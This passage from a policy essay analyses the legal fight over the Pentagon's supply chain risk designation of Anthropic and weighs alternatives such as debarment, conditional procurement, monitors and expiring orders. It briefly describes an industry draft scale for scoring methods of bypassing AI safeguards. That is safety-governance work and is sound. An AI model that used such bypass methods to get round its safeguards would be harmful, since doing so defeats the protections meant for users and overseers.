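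The February demand was much harder to meet, and Anthropic couldn't be sure that meeting it would prevent the designation. Hegseth said that accepting "all lawful uses" would do so, but government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided the designation by accepting the terms on 27 February. If Lin was right, $p$ was close to zero.

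Michael, however, later wrote in an email that a deal was close, and Lin thought the government might well have quietly made one after punishing Anthropic in public. A deal might have ended the exclusion, but no company could safely rely on officials who gave such different accounts of what they wanted.

Other developers now have a reason to test their safeguards harder before release, but also a reason to avoid written limits that a government customer might later want removed.

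### Who should control a military model?

The government argues that elected leaders and their commanders, not suppliers, should decide how the military fights. Michael told the court that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander can't run an operation that way, even if the supplier always agrees.

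Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. The limit was purely contractual, so a commander could have breached it in an emergency and argued about the contract later. The Pentagon's objection is still reasonable, because a military shouldn't have to plan on breaking its contracts.

In its April order, the appeals court was reluctant to have judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case*, opposes the designation but accepts that depending on an AI supplier is a real risk, because the supplier can update its models. He adds that the same is true of most software the government rents, from cloud storage to document-sharing tools.

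Critics worry most about the next developer that wants a safety term in a government contract. Duffy points out that OpenAI's main way to enforce its own terms is to end the contract if the government breaks them. That threat is much weaker if a company that walks away can expect to be blacklisted. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, similarly objects that the September ruling allows an openly stated limit in a contract to count as a supply chain risk.

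Any deterrent effect on competitors is more likely to appear in the contract terms they can enforce than in the red lines they announce. But OpenAI and Google may have accepted weaker terms simply because they wanted the business, and OpenAI reached its deal too early to have seen much of the damage to Anthropic.

Both sides' arguments would matter less if the law set limits on military AI. Duffy wants Congress to set them, and Rosen argues that contracts are no substitute for such rules. If Congress prohibited the uses that Anthropic objected to, the Pentagon could keep its "any lawful use" clause and Anthropic would have little left to refuse.

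### Narrower tools

A government that wants to protect its systems or change a firm's conduct has several options short of a broad blacklisting.

| Tool | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ending or not renewing a contract | Removing a distrusted product | Contractors may still use it |
| Conditional procurement | Setting terms before the government depends on a supplier | Good suppliers may not bid |
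| Suspension and debarment | Excluding an untrustworthy supplier after a fair hearing | Can cost a firm all its federal work |
| Time-limited order with stated exit terms | Getting a specific fix quickly | The firm may wait for it to expire |
| Monitors | Checking that a firm keeps its promises | They need access to sensitive information |
| Exemptions for security work | Limiting the damage any of these does to safety | Someone has to define the work |

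Ending the contract would have given the Pentagon most of the protection it wanted. Government lawyers told Lin that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on other work. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that contractors could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system. On that narrow reading, the designation added little to two of the options Rozenshtein lists, which were to end the Pentagon's own agreement and to tell particular contractors not to bring Anthropic in.

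The government argued that ordinary procurement rules would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin pointed to a rule that bars contractors from giving debarred companies subcontracts worth more than \$45,000. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and the standard version of Claude may be one, so the government may have been right. Section 3252 required Hegseth to consider such alternatives. He stated that none was reasonably available, but Lin found no evidence in the record that anyone had examined them.

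Debarment is fairer than the designation but not necessarily milder. The company gets notice, a chance to respond and a decision from an official shielded from political pressure. But if the decision goes against it, it can lose business across the whole federal government. Rozenshtein quotes a procurement expert who calls this "the corporate death penalty".

Conditional procurement could have addressed Michael's fears most directly. The Pentagon could require every AI supplier to leave a delivered model unchanged, let the military keep using a tested version for a fixed number of years, and give notice before withdrawing support. A supplier that disliked these terms could decline to bid without officials having to call it a threat. The Pentagon could also include "any lawful use" in the contract, but some of the best developers might then stay away.

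Orders with an expiry date and published terms for lifting them suit cases like the one in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government never made that order public. Customers and competitors therefore couldn't tell what would end it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies the lack of a set process for approving frontier models as the main lesson of the episode.

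Clear terms raise $p$ because the firm knows what it has to do, but a short time limit lowers $L$ because the firm can wait for the order to expire. Officials can balance the two by making the order renewable if independent testers find that the fault remains.

Such an order needs an agreed measure of how serious a fault is. Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft scores a method of bypassing safeguards on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Officials could reserve emergency orders for faults above a certain score. But they shouldn't let the companies set the scale alone, because every developer has an interest in scoring its own faults low.

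Monitors make a firm's promises more believable, which helps the firm as well as the government. ZTE had both a court-appointed monitor from 2017 and a compliance team that the Commerce Department chose in 2018, according to Compliance Week. Checking a shipment against a list of banned customers is much easier than checking whether a model will behave safely, so an AI developer's monitors would need technical skill and computing time. They would also see valuable secrets. A developer in a political dispute with the government would have good reason to want a court or another neutral body to choose its monitors.

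Any of these tools can include an exemption for security work, as BIS granted for vulnerability reports to Huawei. The June order needed one because it kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using Fable 5 to help fix the weakness that worried officials. An exemption could have let vetted staff and allied governments' testers keep working on that weakness while the public waited for access.
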